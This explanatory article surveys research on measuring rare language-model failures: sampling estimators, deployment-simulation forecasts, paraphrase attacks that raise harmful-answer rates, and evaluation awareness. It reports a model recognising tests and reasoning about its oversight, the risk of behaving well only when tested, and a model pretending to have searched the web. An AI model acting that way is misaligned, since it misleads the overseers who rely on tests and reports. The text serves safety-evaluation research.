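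Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied the same task and found that the importance sampling methods that had performed best often found no suitable input for the rarest tokens and returned zero. Wu and Hilton had corrected such zeros with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, but a developer would not have those probabilities. Parulekar and Liu's own method reaches the rare event in stages, like Norden and colleagues' search for crashes, but moves through the model's internal states instead of through texts. It was the most accurate, or tied for most accurate, when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method scored best because it tends to overestimate.

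The values treated as true are also uncertain for the rarest tokens, because measuring them by sampling runs into the same limit that the methods are meant to overcome. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured frequency has a standard error of about 50%.

Harm comes from whole answers rather than single tokens. Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of harmful answers by altering a model's internal values so that it complied with harmful requests more often, then reweighting its answers to reflect their probabilities under the original model. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original model directly. The weights are more trustworthy than those for traffic scenarios, because the probability of every answer can be computed under both models, whereas nobody knows the exact probability of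 a cut-in. The estimate can still miss a kind of failure that the altered model rarely produces.

Dorman and colleagues asked how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. Their program cuts a story at a random point, has the model generate a new ending, and tends to keep the endings that are harder to read. Using about as many tokens as 4.2 million plain samples, the program reached outcomes orders of magnitude rarer than those samples did. Many of these stories repeated one syllable dozens of times, which the model had not learned from the children's stories.

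A calculation that uses no samples would avoid the limit, as it did for Knuth and Yao's die. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), also from the Alignment Research Center, describes such a method for simple neural networks with random, untrained weights. No comparable method exists yet for a trained language model.

### Where the comparison with dice fails

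The count of a million clean answers applies to prompts drawn from real use, but most safety tests use prompts that somebody wrote or chose to be difficult. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tried to test new models on realistic prompts. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next answer. They used the share of bad answers to forecast how often the new model would answer badly after release.

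The forecasts were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, they predicted the direction correctly in 92% of comparable cases, compared with 54% for OpenAI's set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4 they were no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. The largest error was in forecasting how often a model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the test software and the real service, which a larger sample would not have removed.

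They also predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur at a rate of about 0.003% or more, and found none after GPT-5.4's release. The rule of three gives the same limit when 100,000 conversations show no misbehaviour. With a billion uses a day, a behaviour just below that limit could still occur nearly 30,000 times daily.

Users also differ from people rolling dice because some of them look for failures. In the earlier bag of loaded dice, such a user can find the most heavily loaded die and roll only that one. If a prompt leads to a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, sending it 10,000 times gives a 63% chance of getting at least one. Rewording the prompt is faster than repeating it. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each request that kept its meaning and used no tricks to get around the safety training. For a request about spreading xenophobia, the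 most effective paraphrase raised Qwen2.5-7B's probability of a harmful answer from 0.02% to 45%. The average failure rate over ordinary prompts therefore puts no limit on the rate a determined user can find. Jones and colleagues state that their forecasts do not cover attackers who adapt to the model.

Unlike a die, a language model may respond to signs that it is being tested, because it receives the test as text. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own earlier work and asked it to tell tests from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from standard tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py" were common clues. Recognising a test does not by itself change an answer, but in tests for deception and cheating, the model reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of cases, compared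 with 0.12% in real use. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, its failure rate in real use cannot be estimated from tests it detects, however many it passes.

With the simulated conversations, these signs of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real use. That is harder to achieve for models that act as agents, which edit files, run programs and send messages. Testing an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the responses from files and services. When this model had little information about the real files and services, a language model used as a checker mistook the simulated run for the real one in only 11.6% of comparisons. When the simulating model had the original records, a copy of the code and read-only access to the services, the share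 rose to 49.5%, where 50% would mean that the checker could not tell the runs apart. Differences that the checker overlooked could still affect how the agent behaves.
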